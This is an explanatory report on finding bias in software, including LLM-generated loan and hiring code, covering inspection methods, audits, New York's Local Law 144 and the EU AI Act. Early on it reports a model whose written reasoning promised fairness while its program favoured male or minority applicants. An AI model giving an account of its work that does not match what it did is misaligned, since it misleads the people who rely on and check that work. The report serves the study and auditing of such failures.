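GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine others in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, including recent ones that write out their reasoning before the code. The tasks concerned hiring, college admission and medical treatment. Reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, but the effect varied widely. The share fell from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and rose from 60% to 64% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

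Part of the improvement in fairness may come from worse code. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score from PyLint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style, fell from 0.83 to 0.47. A program that is missing some decision rules has fewer rules that could be biased, so an inspector should check that a program does what it is meant to do before calling it fair.

A language model can give reasoning that sounds fair and still write biased code, so the inspector has to check the code itself. In one example, a model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and not disadvantage certain groups, but its program gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

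Newer models are also fairly good at finding explicit bias. Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, labelled 784 generated functions by hand and compared the labels with two models' verdicts:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-coder | 68.6% | 80.2% |

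About one in six of Gemini's warnings was false, and it missed about one in 23 biased functions. About three in ten of Qwen3-coder's warnings were false, and it missed one in five biased functions. Gemini had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had refined the instructions on that model.

These figures cover only bias visible in a single function. Basha and colleagues left out several kinds that depend on the wider system or its data, such as a measure that poorly represents what it is meant to measure. A reviewer that saw only one function could not have discovered that health cost was a bad substitute for health need.

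None of these studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026, so the error rates they report are only a rough guide to current coding agents. An inspector can test a reviewer directly by planting known faults in a sample of programs and counting how many the reviewer finds.

### Repairing code with test results

The results of paired tests show a reviewer whether a condition matters. Huang and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to avoid bias, which reduced the share of biased programs from 59.9% to 36.2%. When they used the same wording but also gave GPT-4 the failed tests and asked for corrections, the share fell to 10.5%. With the most effective prompt, it fell to 4.8%. Ling and colleagues report reductions of up to 90% from feeding Solar's results back to the model.

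Chen and colleagues gave a reviewing model the percentage of people who would get a different decision if the protected attribute changed. After up to five rounds of repair on the Adult data, this percentage fell from 93% to 6% for marital status, but only from 99% to 47% for age. They suggest that models do not consistently treat age as a protected attribute. Even a measured difference may not lead to a repair if the reviewing model classifies it as reasonable.

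Chen and colleagues used the same measure to guide the repairs and to score the final program, which could let a model fix only the cases it was shown. If the tests compare ages 25, 40 and 60, a repaired program might still treat people over 70 differently. The inspector should hold back some test values for the final check.

### A procedure for generated code

For the bank's loan program, the evidence supports the following order:

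1. **List the allowed attributes before generating any code.** The bank might allow income, existing debt, loan amount and past missed payments. Everything else is off limits unless someone adds it to the list with a reason. The request to the model should include this list and name the protected attributes that the program must not use.

2. **Scan the code.** A data-flow tool or a language model lists every attribute that affects the decision, and the inspector compares the result with the allowed list. Attributes used only to measure fairness get a separate entry. If a language model does the scan, it should report all uses, including those it considers justified.

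3. **Run paired tests.** An if-statement program can be tested at once, but a pipeline has to be trained first. The inspector also compares approval and error rates between groups, to catch the effect of proxies.

4. **Have a person settle disputed uses.** Suppose the model adds the condition `employment_status == "employed"`. The paired tests show that the program refuses a retired applicant with a pension of $35,000 and approves an employed applicant with the same income and debts. A reviewing model might accept this because jobs and repayment are related. A credit officer can check whether retired borrowers with similar incomes really default more often, and a lawyer can check whether the condition amounts to age discrimination.

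The bank records the decision, the reason and the name of the person responsible, then updates the allowed list. If the model later rewrites the program, even in response to the same request, the bank has to repeat the scan and the tests.

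## Judging what an inspection has covered and what it has missed

An inspector who has read the bank's code, traced its records and tested its decisions may still have missed a bias, because each method can detect only certain causes. In the table below, "finds" means a method can show that the problem is present, and "hints at" means it only gives the inspector a reason to look further. Pipeline tracing counts each group's rows as the code runs, testing runs the finished program on chosen applicants, and verification proves a property of that program.

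| Source of bias | Reading | Flow tracking | Pipeline tracing | Testing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of a protected attribute | finds | finds | hints at | finds | finds |
| Proxy | hints at | finds | cannot see | hints at | hints at |
| Lost records | hints at | hints at | finds | cannot see | cannot see |
| Label | hints at | hints at | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see |
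| Training choice | hints at | cannot see | cannot see | hints at | cannot see |
| Unrepresentative data | hints at | cannot see | hints at | cannot see | cannot see |
| Deployment and use | hints at | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see |

Four of the seven rows contain no "finds", so the inspector needs other evidence for them. Judging a label requires an independent record of what the label is meant to measure, which the health researchers had. The inspector also needs retrained models to judge a suspicious training choice, a count of everyone who applied to judge whether the data are representative, and records of what staff did with the scores to judge deployment.

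### Cells that are open to dispute

A simple flow-tracking tool that follows columns can show that the postcode reaches the model, but this only hints that the postcode acts as a proxy. To show that it does, the inspector has to add measures of association and influence. Datta and colleagues provide such measures, but theirs do not cover deep neural networks.

Testing can only suggest that a proxy exists, because a paired test that changes only the applicant's sex misses proxies. If the program passes that test but still approves fewer women, possible explanations include a proxy and a real difference in repayment. Verification can also only suggest a proxy, because its result depends on the population model.

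Pipeline tracing can only hint at direct use of a protected attribute, because mlinspect checks only the names of features. It is also limited in detecting unrepresentative data, since it can show that 63 members of group B remain in the table, but not how many there should have been at the start.

An inspector can test the effect of a decision threshold by changing it, which doesn't require retraining the model. For most other training choices, a test of the finished program shows a gap between groups but not which setting produced it.

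Among these methods, only verification and the stricter kinds of flow analysis can prove that a program never uses an attribute, and only for the code and inputs they cover. With any other method, the program may still use the attribute even if the inspection finds nothing.

### Stages with and without detection tools

Black and colleagues examined about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 that dealt with a particular stage of the pipeline. Of these, 67 offered a way to measure unfairness, but 15 of them only proposed new fairness metrics. The other 52, or 17% of the roughly 300, gave a general technique for detecting a specific source of unfairness or estimating its size.

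| Stage | What the survey found | Other and later work |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a system, and choosing its target | Guidelines and checklists, with little evidence of how well they work | Still few studies |
| Data collection | Worksheets for documenting datasets, and many ways to correct biased data | *FairLint-DL* gives an early warning from the dataset alone |
| Preprocessing | Tools for finding proxies and biased features, but none for mapping the effects of preprocessing choices | fair-DAGs, mlinspect, mlwhatif |
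| Modelling | Many ways to reduce bias, but no tools for measuring how a modelling choice affects fairness | Hyperparameter searches, and experiments that vary the seed or data order |
| Testing and validation | Toolkits that measure a gap but not which stage caused it | A rule for comparing single training runs |
| Deployment and monitoring | Software that tracks fairness over time, but no techniques for bias that arises when people use the predictions | Still few studies |

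Some of these gaps were smaller than they appear in the survey, which covered conferences on machine learning, AI ethics and human-computer interaction, plus widely cited papers from elsewhere. By 2022, database researchers had built fair-DAGs and mlinspect, and software engineers had built the hyperparameter search tool. An inspector who looks for tools in only one field is likely to miss some.

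The early and late stages of development still receive little study. In Nepomuceno and Petrillo's mapping of 95 studies, updated in September 2025, only six concern problem definition, seven deployment and nine maintenance. Another of their classifications puts 34 studies under monitoring and retraining, but 30 of those also count as testing. Of the 95 studies, 75 aim to find bias and only 21 try to explain it. The researchers searched for papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", so they probably missed relevant work that uses other terms.

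Black and colleagues describe a monitoring method called fairness-aware programming. A programmer attaches a condition to a function, for example that women's approval rate must be at least 80% of men's, and gets a warning if the running program violates it. The method cannot express conditions about individuals, such as those checked by a paired test.

No such monitor can predict how staff will respond to a score. Black and colleagues cite experiments in which online workers showed racial bias when they used a model's predictions, and studies of child-welfare screening in which staff reduced the gap between Black and white children. The same code could therefore widen or narrow the gap depending on who uses it.

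For stages without tools, an inspector can use the questions in Black and colleagues' "pipeline cards", a form for documenting design choices. One question is whether the program matches records equally well for everyone. A match on surnames may fail more often for women who changed their name when they married, or for Hispanic people with two surnames. Another is what happens after the prediction. If the bank phones applicants to request missing documents but calls only in English, some will lose their loan for a reason that is not in the model.

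Black and colleagues also found little research on how problems at different stages interact. They cite a study in which a method for correcting an unrepresentative sample made the model less fair because the labels were biased too. Checking every stage separately does not rule out such a problem.

### Four practical limits, and what to do about them

An inspector cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and a lender may not record protected attributes such as ethnicity. Ethnicity can be estimated from names and addresses, but mistakes make the groups look more alike. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 people in group A and 42 of 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.70. If the estimate puts 20 people from each group into the other, regardless of the decision they received, the apparent approval rates are 56.4% and 45.6%. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the bank appears to satisfy the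 four-fifths rule.

An inspector can partly correct for this by asking a sample of applicants for their ethnicity and measuring how often the estimate is wrong. Here the estimate is right for 80% of each group and wrong for 20%, so the inspector divides the apparent gap of 10.8 percentage points by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and recovers the true gap of 18. This correction fails if the mistakes are related to the decision, for instance if the estimate is less accurate for rejected applicants.

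Tools such as mlinspect skip operations they do not recognise, including those from unsupported libraries. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 fairness tools and found that those still maintained supported only Python and R. Fifty-two of the 62 worked with classification models, but only 10 worked with language models or other text-processing models.

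If the tool recorded only 34 of the 41 data operations in the source code, the inspector needs to count the records in each group by hand for the other seven. For steps written as database queries, the inspector can run a query that counts the records in each group before and after the step.

A bank may buy a fraud score from a company that keeps its model and code secret. Unless a law or contract gives the inspector access, the inspector has to treat the score as one more input column. The inspector can compare the score's errors between groups, then retrain the bank's model without the score and see how much the gap in approvals changes. Paired tests may be impossible if the supplier looks people up in its own records, because it will have no score for an invented applicant. The bank should at least ask what the score predicts, which people were in the training data and how the supplier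 announces new versions.

**Code that differs from what is deployed.** A company may update its model during an inspection, leaving the inspector with findings about an old version. In 2020 the online lender Upstart agreed to an investigation of racial discrimination in its lending model. According to Black and colleagues, the investigators tried many combinations of features and found a candidate for a less discriminatory model with similar performance, but Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

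A simple check is to compare the file hashes of the inspected and installed versions. A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The inspector can also run past applications through the inspected code and compare the results with the logged decisions. If all of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions match, the true mismatch rate is probably below 0.3%. If seven differ, the inspector should look for what those applicants have in common. The bank should keep an unchanged copy of the system and record every change made during the inspection.

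### What developers use in practice

Most developers do not work with the methods in the table. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched public GitHub projects for 13 Python fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidate projects, 204 used one of the libraries. About 71% of these were for learning or exploration, and only 60 addressed a real-world problem, such as credit approval.

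The real-world share may be higher than this, because the researchers left out real-world projects with a single contributor and could not see companies' private code. But using a library does not show that anyone checked for bias. One project called only a function that converts data to another format, which has no effect on fairness.

The libraries provide fairness measures, algorithms for reducing bias and sample datasets. The bank can use them to see that group B has a lower approval rate, but it needs other tools to find the join responsible. The real-world projects mostly measured group fairness. Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts in which users and developers discussed problems with the libraries. Users often did not know what fairness should mean in their case, or how to check the result after applying a method to reduce bias.

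Interview findings are similar. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who worked on four AI projects at a South American software company. The interviewees' methods were mostly ad hoc. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, with little involvement from professional testers. They checked the variety of users, the consistency of the model and the balance of the data, rather than the code that turns the data into a model.

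One participant described using accuracy, recall and precision to check for apparent biases, which works only if these metrics are calculated separately for each group. Several participants had not tested their models on extreme changes in the data, such as large variations in lighting, and some said that pressure for quick results had kept them from investigating bias in depth. Four projects at one company cannot represent the whole industry, but these problems are probably not unusual.

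Tools can also fall out of use. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) classifies 32.2% of open-source fairness tools as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, and reports that 53% became inactive within three years. These figures are approximate because a statistical model assigned each project's status and the paper gives the number of tools as 50, 61 and 62 in different places.

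A tool that is no longer maintained may still work, but it is risky if it depends on the details of another library. For example, a tool that replaces functions in pandas may miss operations after pandas changes. Before relying on a clean result, the inspector should run the tool on a copy of the bank's script with a known fault added, such as a filter that removes half of group B.

### Why detection rates are poorly known

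To measure what share of real faults a method finds, researchers need real programs with known faults. Security researchers have collections of such programs, and PyFlow's developers tested their tool on one, but fairness researchers have no widely used equivalent. Black and colleagues note that there isn't even a single catalogue of the steps developers take in real pipelines.

Most fairness studies use a few old datasets, which are tables of people rather than programs with known faults. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found the Adult data in 48 of their 95 studies, German Credit in 37, COMPAS in 30 and Bank Marketing in 27. FairLint-DL's three test datasets are all on this list. A tool may correctly report a gap in the Adult data, but there is no agreed answer about which processing step, if any, caused it.

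Some researchers judge a tool by whether fairness improves after a repair. *FairFLRep* (2025) presents a tool that locates and repairs the parts of a neural network associated with unfair predictions, and compares fairness scores before and after. A better score shows that the repair helped on that dataset, but the tool may still have missed the original cause, which could be a filter that removed records before training began.

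Researchers know where planted faults are, but they usually plant only a few, of the kinds they thought of. Remi located the faults in five of six small programs. Even if real faults resemble the planted ones, the 95% interval for its success rate, based on only six programs, runs from about 36% to almost 100%.

Two inspectors working separately can roughly estimate how many problems they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 problems and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second inspector found half of the problems that the first one found. If she also found half of all the problems, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because some problems are hard for anyone to spot.

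### How to word a finding

A finding should name the version and part of the code inspected, the method and the data used, and anything left unchecked. It should list "checked and found nothing" separately from "not checked". Its verbs should also match the evidence. Reading the code may be enough to say that a program *uses* an attribute, but saying that the attribute *affects* decisions requires a test or a proof. To say that a step *widens* a gap, the inspector has to compare models trained with and without it.

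The examples below use the loan program:

| Claim that goes too far | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The system does not discriminate by sex. | In version 3.2, flow tracking found no path from the customer's recorded sex to the model's features. The inspection did not cover proxies. |
| The program treats women and men alike. | Changing sex and title altered none of 1,000 decisions on randomly generated applicants. The true rate for such applicants is probably below 0.3%. |
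| The pipeline loses no minority applicants. | Group B's share stayed between 19% and 20% through the 34 operations that the tool recorded. Seven operations and the original database query remain unchecked. |
| The county filter caused the gap in approvals. | Removing the filter and retraining once reduced the gap from 18 to 11 percentage points. The inspection did not measure how much the gap varies between training runs. |

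Inspectors should also date each finding. If the bank retrains the model on new records, it has to test the model's decisions again, even if the code hasn't changed.

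## How audits, laws and standards assess fairness, and when they reach the code

An employer in New York City can meet its legal duty to audit a hiring tool for bias without anyone opening the tool's source code. Code inspection is one of three common kinds of fairness assessment. The others are the outcome audit and the governance assessment, which reviews the policies, documents, roles and processes by which an organisation manages bias. For the bank's loan program, the three differ as follows:

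| | Code inspection | Outcome audit | Governance assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which step creates or widens a difference between groups? | How large is the difference in decisions or errors? | Does the bank have people and procedures that can find bias and fix it? |
| Evidence | Source code, the data at each step, and a way to rerun the program | Decisions and each applicant's group, plus repayment records to compare errors | Policies, design documents, test reports and interviews |
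| Who can do it | Bank staff, or an outsider with access to the code | Anyone who has the decisions or can submit test applications | Internal auditors, consultants or a regulator |
| What a good result leaves open | Whether staff use the scores fairly | What causes any gap, and whether faults cancel out | Whether the program's decisions are fair |

Different kinds of assessment can produce different results. If one fault lowers group B's approval rate by six percentage points and another raises it by six, an outcome audit finds no gap, although a code inspection could find both faults. A bank can also have a fairness committee and complete paperwork while a join in its code drops a third of group B's records without raising an error.

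Lenders and Calders (2023) reviewed the field in *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* and found that laws and proposals gave auditors little guidance on which parts of a system to examine. They cite a study of auditors which found that assessing a model's predictions and data is the most common part of a bias audit.

### The five stages of an internal audit

Organisations can audit their own systems before release, when changes are cheap and nobody has yet suffered harm. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for this, which they call SMACTR after its five stages. Tagharobi and Simbeck drew on it for their audit of Moodle. Each stage produces documents for a final report:

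| Stage | What the auditors do | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and likely social effects against the organisation's stated principles | Ask who would suffer most from a wrongful refusal |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Learn that one team writes the joins and another sets the threshold |
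| Artifact collection | Check that the documents on the data and the model exist | Discover that nobody recorded why the data cover only online applications |
| Testing | Try inputs likely to cause failures, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity | Run paired tests and compare error rates between groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles, and agree on repairs or recommend stopping the project | Correct the join and retrain the model, or delay the release |

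The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method used in safety engineering. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors note that it may not work for autistic people or people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less usual, and the company can respond by using more varied training data and letting users switch the feature off. The second is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. In this case, the company may cancel the project after the audit.

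The procedure includes no report on the source code, but internal auditors can get the code, so they could add flow tracking or row counts to the testing stage. The interviews would help them decide where to look. Raji and colleagues warn that teams can each make a sensible local decision and still cause a failure together, as with the two functions that jointly deleted every applicant with a blank income.

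They also describe a precedent from accounting. When companies began to computerise their books in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". After the Equity Funding fraud and a US anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine the systems themselves.

Internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can turn into reputation management. Their procedure also does not specify how close to equal two groups' results must be. Because both products in the paper are imaginary, it gives no evidence of how many real faults such an audit would find.

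### What New York City's bias audit computes

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that rely heavily on automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in New York City. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

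The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and states how many people the calculations omit because their group is unknown. These are some of the figures in the department's own example:

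| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last row is the only one in the example with a ratio below 0.80, and it appears only because the auditor combined sex with race. The group has just 17 applicants, so selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have omitted this ratio, because the rule allows that for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then give the reason and the group's size and selection rate.

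Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the department's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Under the law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although it might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The ratio between groups can then differ greatly from the ratio of their actual selection rates. Suppose 100 people from each of groups A and B apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The audit's ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 from group A and 4 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

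An auditor could do all the required calculations in a spreadsheet, using only outcomes. The rule doesn't require anyone to read the code, check the training data or ask what the tool predicts. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.70 doesn't have to find out why. The audit also doesn't measure errors, so it can't show whether a tool rejects well-qualified women more often than well-qualified men. It doesn't cover age or disability.

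A favourable ratio can also hide an earlier problem. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders give the example of an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. The ratio is 1.00, but almost no women applied. They propose comparing three datasets: the training records, the records from actual use, and population statistics. A difference between the training records and the population statistics might reveal that a company's reputation keeps women from applying.

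Two of the three researchers work for Eticas.ai, which conducts such audits, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument still holds, but a shortage of female applicants doesn't prove that the employer caused it.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audit results. They found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits from only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications.

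This gap doesn't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In an earlier study, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

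Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.80, and none of these low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in a smaller set of reports exceeded 0.80. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

The quality of the data is a bigger concern. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the missing cases far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x people have no recorded group, then

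s / (n + x) ≤ SR ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the ratio if all the missing people belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the ratio if it selected them all. The department's example leaves out 250 people. If they were all Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84.

Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme. If the missing people had the same racial mix as the others, about 38 of them would be Black, and the range would narrow to 0.77 to 0.94. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. In the department's example, even the milder range includes values below the four-fifths threshold, so the published ratio of 0.84 is not enough to show whether the tool meets it.

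Some audits had little connection with the employer that published them. The rule lets several employers pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the one publishing the audit. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real use. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit would find equal treatment whatever the tool did.

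Employers could also replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register that keeps every version, with a version number for each tool. A code inspector would want the same information, because an impact ratio from 2023 is weak evidence about a program that the vendor rewrote in 2024.

### Enforcement in New York

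In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible relied largely on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

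This check compared paperwork with the rule, so the 17 problems are possible breaches of the audit and disclosure duties and don't show that 17 tools discriminated. The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would bring officials closer to the tools, but they wouldn't involve reviewing the code.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for investigations that depend on data. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

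### Data and documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the pipeline than Local Law 144 does. It places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. A bank that develops its own loan program is a provider.

Article 10, as adopted in 2024, covers training, validation and test data. Providers' data management must cover the choices behind the data, the data's origin, and steps such as labelling, cleaning and combining records. Providers must state what they assume the data measure, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used.

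Many of the faults in the loan example fall under these duties. The join that drops group B is a way of combining records, and treating late payment as a measure of creditworthiness is an assumption about what the data measure. But Article 10 does not prescribe a fairness measure, a threshold or a method of inspection. One bank might count the records in each group before and after every step, and another might write a paragraph saying it considered the risk. A regulator or court would have to decide whether the paragraph was enough.

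A provider checking for bias may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which data-protection law treats as sensitive. The EU AI Act allows this under strict conditions, and a 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for some bias-detection processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 11 and Annex IV list the technical documentation a provider must prepare before a system goes on the market. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the program optimises, how the provider obtained and cleaned the data, and the test results, including any on potentially discriminatory effects. The list does not include source code. For most high-risk uses, including credit, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to check the documents before the system goes into use.

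An inspector can check the code against this documentation. If the documentation describes four cleaning steps and the code contains seven, the three undocumented steps deserve attention first.

### When EU authorities may see the source code

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, a right to see source code in some cases. In the original 2024 text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, paragraph 13 requires the authority to make a reasoned request. Access must be necessary to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 10, and the authority must have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

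Suppose an authority receives complaints that the bank refuses too many people from group B. It first asks for the documentation, which says that the pipeline matches applicants to credit bureau records. It then asks for the data and finds that 20% of past applicants belong to group B but only 9% of the training records do. The documentation doesn't explain the difference. The authority now has a good case for seeing the code, because the data show that group B's share fell but not which step caused it.

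This order protects trade secrets and spares the authority from reading code when a simpler test would do. But the authority needs signs of a problem before it can look for the cause, so a fault that leaves no trace in the documents or the supplied data may never justify a request. Only authorities have this right, so a rejected applicant, a journalist or a university researcher cannot use it.

The Act's main duties do not yet apply to loan and hiring systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to move the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). The start date for high-risk systems built into other products is 2 August 2028.

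Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties on data and documentation. An authority can request code only to check requirements from that chapter, so it will have little basis for requesting a bank's code before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 74* page is useful for preparing such a request because it has the consolidated text, with labels on the passages that the Omnibus changed.

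### Two technical standards

One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the standards they need, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Standards are meant to turn a general duty, such as examining data for bias, into steps an engineer can follow. Two existing standards deal with bias directly.

IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from a professional body for engineers, sets out a process for dealing with bias throughout a system's life. The organisation keeps a "bias profile", a running record of its decisions about bias. The organisation also identifies the people the system may affect, checks how well the data represent them, assesses the risks, and watches for changes after release. For the bank, the profile should record why the data cover only online applicants and who accepted that choice.

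ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024 by the two main international standards bodies, is narrower and more technical. It describes ways to treat unwanted bias at each stage of developing models that sort people into classes or predict a number. These include changing the data (for instance, by collecting more records from a small group), changing the training procedure, and adjusting the model's outputs.

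The IEEE standard therefore gives an inspector a record of decisions, and the ISO/IEC document offers treatments for a bias already found. Following either one doesn't show that a particular join or threshold is harmless. A treatment can also fail, as when reweighting by skin tone left the coding agents' cancer models no fairer, so the organisation has to measure the treatment's effect.

### Auditing through queries alone

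An outsider without a right to the code can still submit inputs and study the answers, but a reliable result may take thousands of queries. Each one costs money, and realistic inputs often contain personal data. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number by choosing the queries carefully. Their method works as follows:

1. It submits a small starting sample to the system.
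2. It trains two stand-in models that both agree with the answers so far. One has the largest gap between groups that it can find, and the other has the smallest.
3. It submits the inputs on which the two stand-ins disagree most.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two gaps are close together, then reports the midpoint.

They first tested it on a toxic-comment detector that they had deliberately biased. The method needed 144 queries to estimate, with an average error below 0.02, how much better the detector ranked comments about one group than about another. Ordinary sampling within each group needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, had to infer people's professions from their biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748.

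The second test is closer to a real audit, and its saving was a factor of five rather than 41. The true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. In both tests the auditors had about 50,000 texts with known groups and correct answers, whereas few outsiders have 50,000 realistic loan applications with repayment records.

Several organisations could combine their audit results. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor submits its own private queries and shares only the number of queries about each of two groups and the number of favourable answers for each group. The auditors then add up these counts.

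Averaging the auditors' separate results instead can mislead. Suppose one auditor gets 60 approvals from 100 applications for group A and 2 from 10 for group B, while another gets 8 from 10 for group A and 70 from 100 for group B. The gaps in favour of group A are 40 and 10 percentage points, which average 25. The combined counts are 68 of 110 for group A and 72 of 110 for group B, a gap of about 4 points in favour of group B. The combined figure is the correct measure of demographic parity for all 220 applications, but the auditors should also report that group A did better in both sets.

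### How an audited company can distort the result

A company that wants a good audit result may supply favourable data, or have several versions of a system tested and publish only the best result. Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "discrimination-hacking" for this kind of selection. The company may also change the system after the audit, or influence one of the auditors.

Biswas and colleagues measured how much dishonest auditors could skew an audit's result. In one simulation, a model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Twenty honest auditors together found the gap. When two dishonest auditors joined and reported invented counts, the combined result fell within the range considered fair.

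Their defence limits how many queries each auditor may contribute per round and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, a clearly unfair model never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the fairness limit remained harder to judge, because a small distortion can change the verdict.

The defence assumes that the company cannot tell an auditor's queries from ordinary ones. If it could, it might give auditors fairer answers than it gives its customers, and every honest auditor would report the same false result. A regulator can reduce this risk by checking logged decisions about real applicants, since the company made those before it knew which cases the regulator would choose. Access to the code helps only if the regulator confirms that the company runs that code in practice.

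### The argument over access to code

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker to account. Disclosure isn't sufficient because people may be unable to predict what a program does by reading its code, and because the code doesn't prove that an agency used that program on a given day. Sandvig and colleagues had similar doubts about code audits.

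Disclosure isn't necessary, they argue, because cryptography can provide some of the same assurance. With a cryptographic commitment, the bank publishes a short string calculated from its program before it makes any decisions. It cannot later substitute another program without detection. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can show that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. The bank could thus prove to a rejected applicant that it applied the committed program to her data, while keeping the program secret.

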